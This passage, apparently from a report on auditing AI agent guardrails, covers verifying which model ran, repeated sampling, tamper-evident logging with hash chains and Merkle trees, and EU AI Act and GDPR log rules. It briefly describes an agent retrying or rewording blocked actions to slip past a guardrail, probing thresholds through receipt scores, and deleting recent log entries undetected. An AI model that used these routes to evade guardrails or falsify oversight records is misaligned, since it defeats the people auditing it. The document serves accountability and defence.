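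One token is rarely enough evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means chance, and counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens at detecting a model whose weights the provider had compressed to 4 bits to save money. Detecting compression of only the cache, a subtler change, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one mixture-of-experts model on mixed hardware, the basic method couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

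A one-word verdict is much too short for Token-DiFR to show that the provider ran the agreed model. Token-DiFR could show this across thousands of verdicts from March taken together, but not for the single verdict on the payroll email.

Fingerprints of the model's activations, its internal numbers, give more information per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests that changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, the method caught every change and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold missed small changes such as compression. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens with a score above 0.999. That might be enough to check one short verdict, provided the guardrail saved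 the fingerprint when it made the decision.

However, a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model chose it. A dishonest provider could write "unsafe" by hand, run the model over it and produce a perfect fingerprint. Token-DiFR would catch this if the model clearly preferred "safe", so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods.

All of these checks require the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have, though some newer methods try to get around this. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client reruns parts of the computation inside a sealed area of a processor. Matching hashes show that nobody changed the stored data, and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a particular model and set of logits, and an auditor checks them with cryptographic methods. A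 substituted model shifts the logits systematically, not just by the numerical noise expected from the right model.

A cryptographic proof of the entire computation gives the strongest guarantee but is slow. Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs about 30 minutes to produce and check a proof for one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 41 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. That is too slow to do before sending an email, but half an hour might be acceptable for a disputed one-word verdict.

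Someone still has to decide how much difference to accept. In the *DiFR* tests, one ordinary serving program differed from the others about as much as a compressed cache did, and *DiFR* left it out of its main set of honest runs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also stresses that a verifier has to specify exactly which results it accepts.

A loose tolerance is a particular problem near the guardrail's threshold. If the email had scored 0.5001 against a threshold of 0.50, untampered runs could fall on either side, so the check would have to accept both a block and an allow. For a score of 0.62, the check could confirm that the block was the model's normal answer, but not that it was right, because the same model given the same incomplete input would make the same mistake.

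### Running the disputed action twenty times

If nobody can verify the original run, the reviewer can still measure how the guardrail usually treats the email. Suppose the guardrail writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so its answers vary. The reviewer runs the stored input 20 times and gets 13 blocks and 7 allows. The best estimate of the chance of a block is 65%, but 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

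$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.65$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, this gives $0.626 \pm 0.193$, or about 43% to 82%. The guardrail could block the email anywhere from slightly less than half the time to about four times out of five. With 130 blocks in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 71%. Even if all 20 runs had ended in a block, the interval would still extend down to about 84%.

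The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the chance of a block stays the same. The reviewer should therefore turn off any cache that could return a stored answer, keep earlier verdicts out of the input and spread the runs over busy and quiet hours. The reviewer should also fix the number of runs beforehand. If the true chance of a block is 65%, an employee who keeps trying has an 88% chance of at least one allow within five runs, so one allow obtained this way is weak evidence that the block was a fluke.

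The 20 runs indicate how likely the guardrail was to block the email at the time of the test. They can't reproduce the block on 30 March, which was the result of a single random draw. The 7 allows show that chance played a large part, and that a colleague sending the same email could easily have got it through. They don't show that the block was wrong, because a guardrail can be inconsistent about an email that the policy clearly forbids. If the model or policy has changed since March, these findings apply only to the new system.

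### Is a repeatable guardrail better?

With a deterministic guardrail, all 20 runs would give the same verdict, which makes the decision easier to review. An engineer can reproduce a wrong block, add the accountant's address to the contact list and run the check again, knowing that any change in the verdict isn't due to chance. Two employees who send identical emails under the same conditions also get the same answer.

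Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default because they think a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty. They report that models which look perfectly reliable in one deterministic run often fail when the prompt is rephrased, and that rare dangerous answers appear only with repeated sampling. Determinism also helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will work every time. An agent that finds a wording that gets a harmful upload past a guardrail could reuse it indefinitely.

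These are good reasons to test a guardrail more than once per case, but weaker reasons to let its live verdicts vary. Randomness doesn't remove an exploit, and it gives an agent that retries a blocked action another chance to succeed. A deterministic guardrail can still indicate uncertainty through its score. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

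Seeded sampling, which SGLang supports, lets an auditor both repeat a verdict and test how much it depended on the random draw. The guardrail records the seed it used for the live verdict, so the auditor can repeat that verdict on the same setup. The auditor can then run the email with 20 other seeds and count how often the verdict changes. Anyone who doubts the count can repeat those runs too.

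## How can an outsider tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

A reviewer who repeats the payroll verdict from a recorded seed still has to trust the record. The company usually holds the only copy and may have a stake in the dispute. It might want the record to show that the employee mistyped the address if the block made the tax filing late, or that an employee sent the file by hand if the guardrail had let it go to a fraudster.

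In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that whoever keeps the log is completely untrusted. They consider it impractical to stop that party from altering or destroying records, so they try to ensure that someone else can detect when this happens.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash (the short fingerprint) of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the company's log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer).

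| Entry | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4106: read payroll file, allow | 2b80 | a91c |
| 4107: email payroll file, block | a91c | 5e07 |
| 4108: email covering note, allow | 5e07 | c3d2 |

The hash in the last column covers everything else in the row. If someone changes "block" to "allow" in entry 4107, its hash becomes, say, 71fb. Entry 4108 still contains the original hash, 5e07, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 4107 also breaks the chain, because entry 4108 then refers to a missing entry.

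To hide the edit, the person has to put 71fb into entry 4108, which changes that entry's own hash, and then update every later entry in the same way. A computer can do this quickly, and the rewritten chain is as consistent as the original. Only someone who had kept c3d2 from before the edit could show that the log had changed.

Removing the latest entries is easier still, because no later entry refers to them. If the company deletes 4107 and 4108 before it adds anything else, the chain ends at 4106 and every remaining link is valid. *PerceptFence*, which filters what a screen-watching assistant can see and say, has this weakness in its audit log, according to its documentation. Its check detects edits and reordering, but it accepts a log that is missing its latest entries, or even an empty one.

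Tallam tested whether a hash chain exposes deletions by removing one random record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and in the other trials the deleted record was the last one. The logs must have been short, because a random deletion from a log of 10,000 entries would hit the last one only once in 10,000 times. But someone who wants to hide a decision made a minute ago would delete from the end of the log. When Tallam added a periodic signed statement of the latest hash, the check exposed every deletion.

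### Protecting old entries from an intruder

Some of the earliest work on secure logs dealt with intruders. A machine can add a code to each entry that only someone with its secret key can compute, but an intruder who steals the key can then forge codes for old entries too. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates to 1998, applied forward-secure authentication to this problem. In a simple version, the machine regularly replaces its key $K_i$ with a new one and erases the old one:

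$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

The hash function $H$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in at 16:00 can't work out the key that the machine used at 15:42, so can't forge the code on the payroll block. This property is called forward integrity. An auditor who has kept the first key somewhere safe can compute all the later ones and check every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that also prevents the intruder from reading entries made before the break-in.

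Forward integrity gives an outsider little protection against the company itself, which could have kept a copy of every key. It also doesn't protect entries written after a break-in. For someone who distrusts the company to trust the log, part of the evidence must be outside the company's control.

### Anchoring and Merkle trees

Anchoring means giving the latest hash to somebody outside the company. Suppose an outside body received c3d2 at 15:44. The company could not then pass off a chain without entry 4107 as complete, because that chain would not produce c3d2. The outside body never sees the entries, so even a newspaper could publish the hash.

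Checking one entry against an anchored chain is slow, though, because the reviewer needs all the entries between it and the anchor. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root of the tree is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two values together. If the payroll block is the second entry, the company proves that it is in the tree by supplying $h_1$ and $H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$. The reviewer computes $h_2$ from the record, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the anchored root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was present, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor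 core.

This kind of proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log, but the company could keep two versions and show a different one to each reviewer. Crosby and Wallach add a second proof, which shows that a newer version contains everything in an older one. Auditors collect roots from many users and ask the company for this second proof for each pair of roots. The company can't supply it if the two roots come from conflicting versions of the log.

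Their design also lets an auditor search the log without reading all of it. If the company labels every branch of the tree with the highest score among the allowed actions below it, and includes the labels in the hashes, an auditor can request, for example, all allowed actions that scored above 0.45 and proof that none were left out. The company must decide which labels to use when it creates the log. The same technique lets a company delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which helps if the log contains staff data that the company isn't allowed to keep.

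These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a company knows nobody will check a particular root, it can falsify the entries behind it without being caught. Auditors can check a random sample of roots, as long as every root has some chance of being selected.

The web already has a public system of this kind for certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to confirm that a site is genuine. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes logs that let anyone check both the organisations that issue certificates and the logs themselves. A guardrail's log could hardly be this open, because it can contain private material such as payroll emails, whereas certificates are already public. But a company can publish the roots without the entries.

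### A flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods for AI agents. Its software chains the records of an agent's actions, including guardrail verdicts. For each batch of 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree and posts a hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Each posted hash also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

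They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often a check exposed it:

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

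The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry. The Merkle trees caught those too because the software had already stored the hashes of each finished batch. Someone who could also rewrite the stored hashes would probably have escaped detection, so the results in the middle column depend on protecting those hashes from changes. A second version of the log is internally consistent, so the check detected it only by comparing it with the anchored hashes.

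The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Records grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network to measure how much computation anchoring requires, then estimated the price from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

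At one event a second, someone has up to 100 seconds to alter entries before the software anchors a batch of 100. Batches of ten would shorten this to 10 seconds and raise the cheaper price to about $23. Either batch size would be fast enough in the payroll case, because the employee objected 16 minutes after the block, and the software would have anchored the record before the company knew there was a dispute.

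Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust it. They think a public blockchain makes sense for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They didn't test their system against the alternatives. Any anchor holds only a hash, so the company still has to keep the record itself. A company can also delay its anchoring, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching.

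### Unaltered, complete and true

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the company wrote them. It is complete if every decision has an entry. Its entries are true if they were correct when the company wrote them. Hashes and anchors provide good evidence of integrity but little evidence that the log is complete or its entries are true.

The guardrail CASCADE recorded the wrong reason for 27 blocks, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries unchanged. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious user could put garbage into their log.

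Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and if the software drops an event before sealing the batch, no later check on the log will reveal the omission. They suggest making a bypass harder by running the recorder inside sealed hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they haven't built this.

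Entries can also go missing by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which one program proposes actions, a second approves them, a third carries them out and a fourth audits the ledger. An action counts as fully covered if the ledger holds its verdict, its execution, a receipt and a closing entry. When actions came one at a time, coverage was 100%. When several programs wrote to the ledger at once, it silently lost records:

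| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The records were lost without any tampering. Jing reduced the loss to zero by making the programs take turns and confirming that each record had reached the disk, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. Some of the damage was easy to overlook because the software that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without a warning. Jing's ledger was a plain text file on one computer, and a database built for simultaneous writing should do much better. But a company could easily make the same mistake, and its tests wouldn't reveal it if they ran one action at a time.

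A hash chain won't necessarily reveal that a record disappeared before the software linked the next one to it, because all the links still match. The company can number every action before the guardrail examines it, so that a lost record leaves a gap in the numbers. It can also send a known number of harmless test actions during busy hours and count the records.

### Matching the log against other records

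The best check on completeness is a log that somebody else keeps. Suppose the mail server sent 212 emails for the office agent on 30 March, and the guardrail's log contains 209 allowed emails. At least three emails were sent with no record that the guardrail allowed them. They may have bypassed the guardrail or gone out despite a block, or their records may be missing from the log. An investigator can identify them by matching each email's identifier, recipient and attachment to a logged decision. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a missing record and a failed delivery would cancel out.

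| | Email in the mail server's log | No email in the mail server's log |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail log shows an allow | Expected | Delivery failed, or the mail log is incomplete |
| Guardrail log shows a block | The block didn't work, or someone sent the email another way | Expected |
| Guardrail log shows nothing | The email bypassed the guardrail, or its record is missing | No sign of any decision |

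Matching the guardrail's log against tool and network logs can expose missing records of allowed actions but not of blocked ones, which is a serious limitation. If the company deletes the record of a blocked payroll email, the mail server has no email to compare with the log, so the deletion looks the same as if the agent had never tried to send one. To detect the deletion, an investigator needs a record of what the agent tried to do, such as its transcript, but the company may also control the transcript and may already have deleted it.

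In Tallam's architecture, the systems that control the network, identities, devices and data each sign a short record of how they carried out a decision, including the decision's identifier. An auditor who has only the data system's records can therefore tell which guardrail records should exist. Tallam also requires any reconstruction to distinguish a missing record from evidence that no action took place.

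How much a match proves depends on who keeps the other log. If the same administrator can edit both the guardrail's log and the mail server's, a match between them is weak evidence. The accountant's mail provider has no reason to help the company, so its record of what arrived is stronger evidence.

A company can also require that an agent's actions be logged before they take effect. Laurie and colleagues intended that browsers would eventually reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. Similarly, a mail server could reject an agent's email unless it came with proof that the log contained an allow verdict for it. This wouldn't expose missing block verdicts, because a blocked email never reaches the server.

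### A receipt for the user

When the guardrail blocks the payroll email, the company could send the employee a receipt, a signed message with the decision number, the time, the verdict and a hash of the full record. If the block were missing from the log and the company denied it had happened, the employee could produce the receipt. If the company later produced a record with a different threshold, its hash wouldn't match the one in the receipt.

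Certificate Transparency has a similar arrangement. A log can issue a signed timestamp for a certificate, and under the IETF's 2021 draft of the standard, the holder can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log fails to provide the proof, that is evidence that it isn't working correctly. The check happens afterwards, so nobody has to wait for it. An employee with a receipt could make the same demand of the company.

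The receipt has to reach the employee as well as the agent, and the employee should pass a copy to an auditor. Crosby and Wallach require users to forward their signed roots immediately, partly because a user might later collude with the company to change an entry. Like any hash, the one on the receipt doesn't show that the record was true.

A receipt that names the file and the recipient puts confidential details on the employee's phone. Sending a hash of the record instead hides those details only if they are hard to guess. A record with one of three verdicts and a score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 303 possible contents, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only to a reviewer.

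The reviewer also needs to read the disputed record without seeing everyone else's. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so the company could open only decision 4107. But anyone who obtained the key for the whole batch, for instance through a court order, could read all the events in it.

Receipts can also help attackers. If the receipt showed a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.50, someone trying to steal data could reword a request and see whether the score fell. The receipt should leave both numbers out, since the hash already commits the company to them. The company also has to guard its signing key, because if the key were stolen, the company could dismiss genuine receipts as forgeries.

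Even with these precautions, a receipt protects only the person who gets it. If the guardrail had wrongly allowed the email, the staff on the payroll sheet would have had the most use for a receipt, but the guardrail's input contained only the file's name, which didn't identify them.

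## Which logs does EU law require, and how long may they be kept?

A receipt for the payroll block is of little use if the company has deleted the record behind it. In the EU, the AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, and the payroll record contains personal data, such as the employee's request and the accountant's address.

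The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't start until December 2027. Even then, they probably won't cover the guardrail that blocked the payroll email.

### What a high-risk system must log

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Article 12 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people notice when it may be dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

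Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to read and rank job applications. The agent tries to download an applicant's portfolio from a personal website, but a guardrail blocks the download because the site is unfamiliar, so the agent ranks the applicant without seeing the portfolio. One such block may not matter much, but the employer might find from the log that the guardrail blocks far more portfolios from applicants in one country. If that gives the employer reason to think the system threatens fundamental rights, the employer must stop using it and inform the supplier and the national authority.

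The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. If a pattern in the system's performance breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, it is a serious incident, which the provider must normally report within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. This helps anyone who wants to run the old guardrail again, but only until the provider informs them.

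Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data for searches that found a match, and who verified the result. It need not include the input data for searches that found no match, so if the system fails to recognise someone, an investigator may have nothing to examine. The same problem can arise with a guardrail that records details of the actions it blocks but not of those it allows.

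### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26(6) require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For the payroll block on 30 March, the six months would end on 30 September.

Providers and customers of hosted guardrails must keep only the logs "under their control". If the provider has the score and the customer has only the telemetry, each must keep its own part, and these two articles don't require either to share it with the other. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

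The provider must keep the technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system's release. An investigator might therefore be able to find out years later how a recruitment system was meant to work, but not what it did with a particular application.

If a company used Claude Code as part of a high-risk system and the transcripts counted as logs, the company would have to keep them for longer than the default 30 days.

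The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, as Anthropic did for Claude Code and OpenAI for Codex. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the Office order these providers to keep any data it needs to check their compliance. The Office normally has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, but an order can't recover logs that the provider deleted after six months.

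### When the duties start

The 2026 amendments postponed the logging articles but did not change them. For stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

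The amendments remove machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 12 and the provider's duty to keep logs, but the amendments don't mention the deployer's duty. A factory that uses such a machine might therefore not have to keep the machine's logs, unless the Commission adds that duty.

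Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Providers update guardrails often. Anthropic, for example, replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier within months, and it isn't clear whether such a change would end the exemption.

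### Does the Act cover a guardrail?

The amendments mention "runtime prompt guardrails" only as one safeguard against AI-generated sexual images. The Act has no specific rule for guardrails on agents, so a guardrail's status depends on general definitions.

A fixed-rule guardrail, such as a ban on sending attachments to unknown addresses, is probably not an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. It could still be part of a larger AI system. A guardrail that uses a language model easily fits the definition, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk.

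The Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Even if an agent's guardrail fits this definition, it is high-risk under the product rules only if it belongs to a product that the listed safety laws regulate and that must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is efficiency. A guardrail that checks the settings an agent sends to such an appliance would probably also be a safety component. The draft counts both false positives and false negatives as failures, so the guardrail could endanger people by blocking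 an emergency shutdown or by allowing a dangerous setting.

The guardrail on the payroll email protects data and isn't part of any such product. The draft also excludes purely financial loss and harm to reputation. It leaves open whether data counts as property, which could matter if a guardrail inside a regulated product allowed an agent to erase a customer's files.

Annex III has a separate entry for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, and the Act excludes components that are solely for cybersecurity from that entry. A guardrail that only detects prompt injection might qualify for this exclusion, but the case is weaker for one that also stops mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

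#### The recruitment agent

Employment is one of the eight areas covered by Annex III, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, so an agent that ranks applicants is very likely to be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as an agent that only finds times for interviews. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their personal qualities is almost certainly profiling.

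It is less clear whether the recruitment agent's guardrail is part of the high-risk system. Its verdicts can change the ranking, as happened when it blocked the portfolio, and an auditor could not explain the result from a log without them, so there is reason to include it. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, which also supports including it. But a company might buy its guardrail separately and use it for all its agents, and the guardrail's provider may never have intended it for recruitment.

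Even if the guardrail is a separate system, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component of it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. The recruitment system's provider could therefore demand the guardrail's verdicts and scores if it needs them for its own logs. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

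#### The coding agent

An ordinary coding agent isn't in a listed area or part of a regulated product, so neither the agent nor its guardrail would normally be high-risk. But under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

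A customer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If a personnel department has a coding agent read application letters and rank the applicants, for example, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documentation and access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Nobody has yet established how much a customer has to do to change a general agent's purpose, or whether one unusual request is enough.

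### Is such a log enough to reconstruct a verdict?

A log could meet the Act's express requirements and still lack most of what a reviewer needs for reconstruction:

| What the reviewer needs | Most high-risk systems | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Not listed | Start and end of each use |
| Input | Not listed | Only for searches that found a match |
| Score and threshold | Not listed | Not listed |
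| Versions of the model, prompt and policy | Not listed | Not listed |
| Person who checked the result | Not listed | Listed |

Legislators listed specific log contents for biometric systems but not for other systems, which suggests that they meant to let providers of the others choose what to log. Article 12 still calls for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could therefore argue that the recruitment guardrail's log must contain the threshold and the policy version, because both are needed to trace why the guardrail blocked a portfolio.

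Under the Act, providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. They must also declare its accuracy in the instructions. A test might require that the guardrail block at most 2% of legitimate downloads, but that requirement would not reveal the cut-off that applied to one applicant's portfolio.

The wording also doesn't guarantee that any logs will exist. Article 12 requires a system that can produce logs, and the retention rules cover only the logs it has produced. If logging were off by default, as Claude Code's debug log is, a deployer might have nothing to keep. The instructions could prevent this by telling deployers to switch logging on, because deployers must follow them. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

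### The logging standards

Technical standards may fill in some of the missing detail. If the EU lists a harmonised standard for the Act in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. Two standards on logging are under development.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. ISO/IEC members voted on the 2025 draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. At that time, its European version was forecast to be published on 14 June 2027.

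The European standard is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which sets out terms, requirements and guidance for AI logging in any sector. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. Its catalogue entry marks it as not harmonised. If both forecasts hold, providers will have about six months between publication and when the duties for stand-alone systems start. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so these dates could easily slip too.

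ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and its drafters intended it for use with a risk management system. The 2025 draft contained an information model, a common structure for log data. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still mentions that model in its summary of the final draft, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* mentions only capabilities and requirements. None of these summaries lists a score, threshold or prompt version as a required field. Until the final text is out, a company that wants to be able to reconstruct verdicts should choose its own fields.

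### The pressure to delete

The GDPR applies to any organisation that handles personal data, whether or not its AI system is high-risk. Four of its principles affect a guardrail's records:

- **Data minimisation.** The company may store only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
- **Storage limitation.** It may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires.
- **Security.** It must protect the data against theft and also against accidental loss.
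- **Accountability.** It must be able to demonstrate that it follows the other principles.

The first two favour small records and early deletion, while accountability is a reason to keep some evidence of how the guardrail treated people's data. If a company deleted everything, it might find it hard to show that its guardrail had handled the payroll staff's data properly. Willison's setting allows transcripts to be kept for 274 years, but a company would struggle to name a purpose that requires keeping them that long.

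The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The two laws are hard to compare on this point because the GDPR doesn't set a period in months. The most sensible reading is that a company must keep the required logs for six months but should leave out unnecessary personal data. After six months, it needs a good reason to keep them longer.

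The six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to the payroll guardrail's logs, so from the first day the company needs a reason to keep the record. The employee's open objection is a good reason. The company can store less without weakening the evidence, for example by keeping one shared copy of each version of the contact list. Article 86 of the AI Act and Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR separately govern whether the employee can demand an explanation or a copy.

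### Full text, redacted text, encryption or a hash

The guardrail's input usually contains the most sensitive data. The company could keep it in four forms, which leave a reviewer with different options:

| | Full text | Redacted text | Encrypted text | Hash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the guardrail received | Yes | Only what remains | Yes, with the key | No |
| Confirm that another copy is genuine | Yes | Only in part | Yes, with the key | Yes, if it is identical |
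| Run the guardrail on the same input | Yes | No | Yes, with the key | Only if a copy survives elsewhere |
| Harm if someone steals the log | High | Lower | Low, unless they also have the key | Low, unless they can guess the contents |

Redacting a log weakens it as evidence. If the company replaces the accountant's address with "[email address]", a reviewer can no longer see whether it was on the contact list. Rerunning the guardrail on the redacted text could also change the verdict, because the wording is different. This does not apply if the company redacts the text before the guardrail receives it, since the redacted version is then the real input.

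If the log keeps only a hash of the guardrail's input, the reviewer would have to reassemble that input exactly from other files, such as the employee's request, because one missing space would change the hash. A hash can still count as personal data if someone can link it to a person, so replacing text with hashes doesn't necessarily end the company's duties under the GDPR.

Encryption is the best of the four for disputes. If each record has its own key, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the company can delete one person's data by destroying one key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in its backups.

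### Testing a retention schedule

A company could combine these forms in a schedule. For example, it could keep the full record for six months, with the input encrypted. It would then destroy the key and the names, but keep the scores, thresholds, versions, reason codes and hashes until the end of the second year. For another three years, it would keep only the hashes and monthly totals. An objection, a reported incident or an order from an authority would stop any further deletion.

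The schedule works well for some challenges and badly for others:

| Event | Time since the verdict | What a reviewer still has |
|---|---|---|
| The employee objects to the payroll block | 16 minutes | The full record |
| A rejected applicant learns about the blocked portfolio | 8 months | Score, threshold and versions, but no input |
| A lender traces a fraudulent loan to a leaked payroll file | 14 months | Score, threshold and versions, but no input |
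| The AI Office opens an investigation | 4 years | Hashes and monthly totals |

The freeze protects the employee even if the review takes a year. The applicant's reviewer could check that the block followed from the recorded score, but not what information the guardrail had about the website. In the fraud case, the company could show that the guardrail had allowed the email, but not whether it had received the message about the accountant's new address. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data that they need for a legal claim, but that doesn't help someone who learns about the decision after the company has destroyed the key.

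A better schedule would depend on how long the harm takes to appear. The company could keep records only briefly for blocks that users see at once, such as a refused command in a coding session, if the AI Act doesn't cover them. For emails that send staff data outside the company, it could keep the encrypted input for two years, because identity fraud may take that long to surface. It should keep recruitment records for at least as long as a rejected applicant has to bring a claim, which varies between countries. The Act supports this approach because it requires an "appropriate" period, with six months only as the minimum. To satisfy the GDPR, the company should write down its reason for each period and restrict who can use the decryption keys.

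## Who has a legal right to an explanation or a challenge?

A company that keeps the payroll record for as long as the law allows can still refuse to show it to the employee. In the EU, whether the employee can insist on seeing it depends mainly on how badly the block affected them. People have strong rights against an automated decision that loses them a job or a loan. Most guardrail blocks only waste somebody's afternoon, and people have few rights against those.

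The rights come from the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions and lets people contest some of them, and Article 15 gives people access to their personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not a right to challenge the decision.

### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

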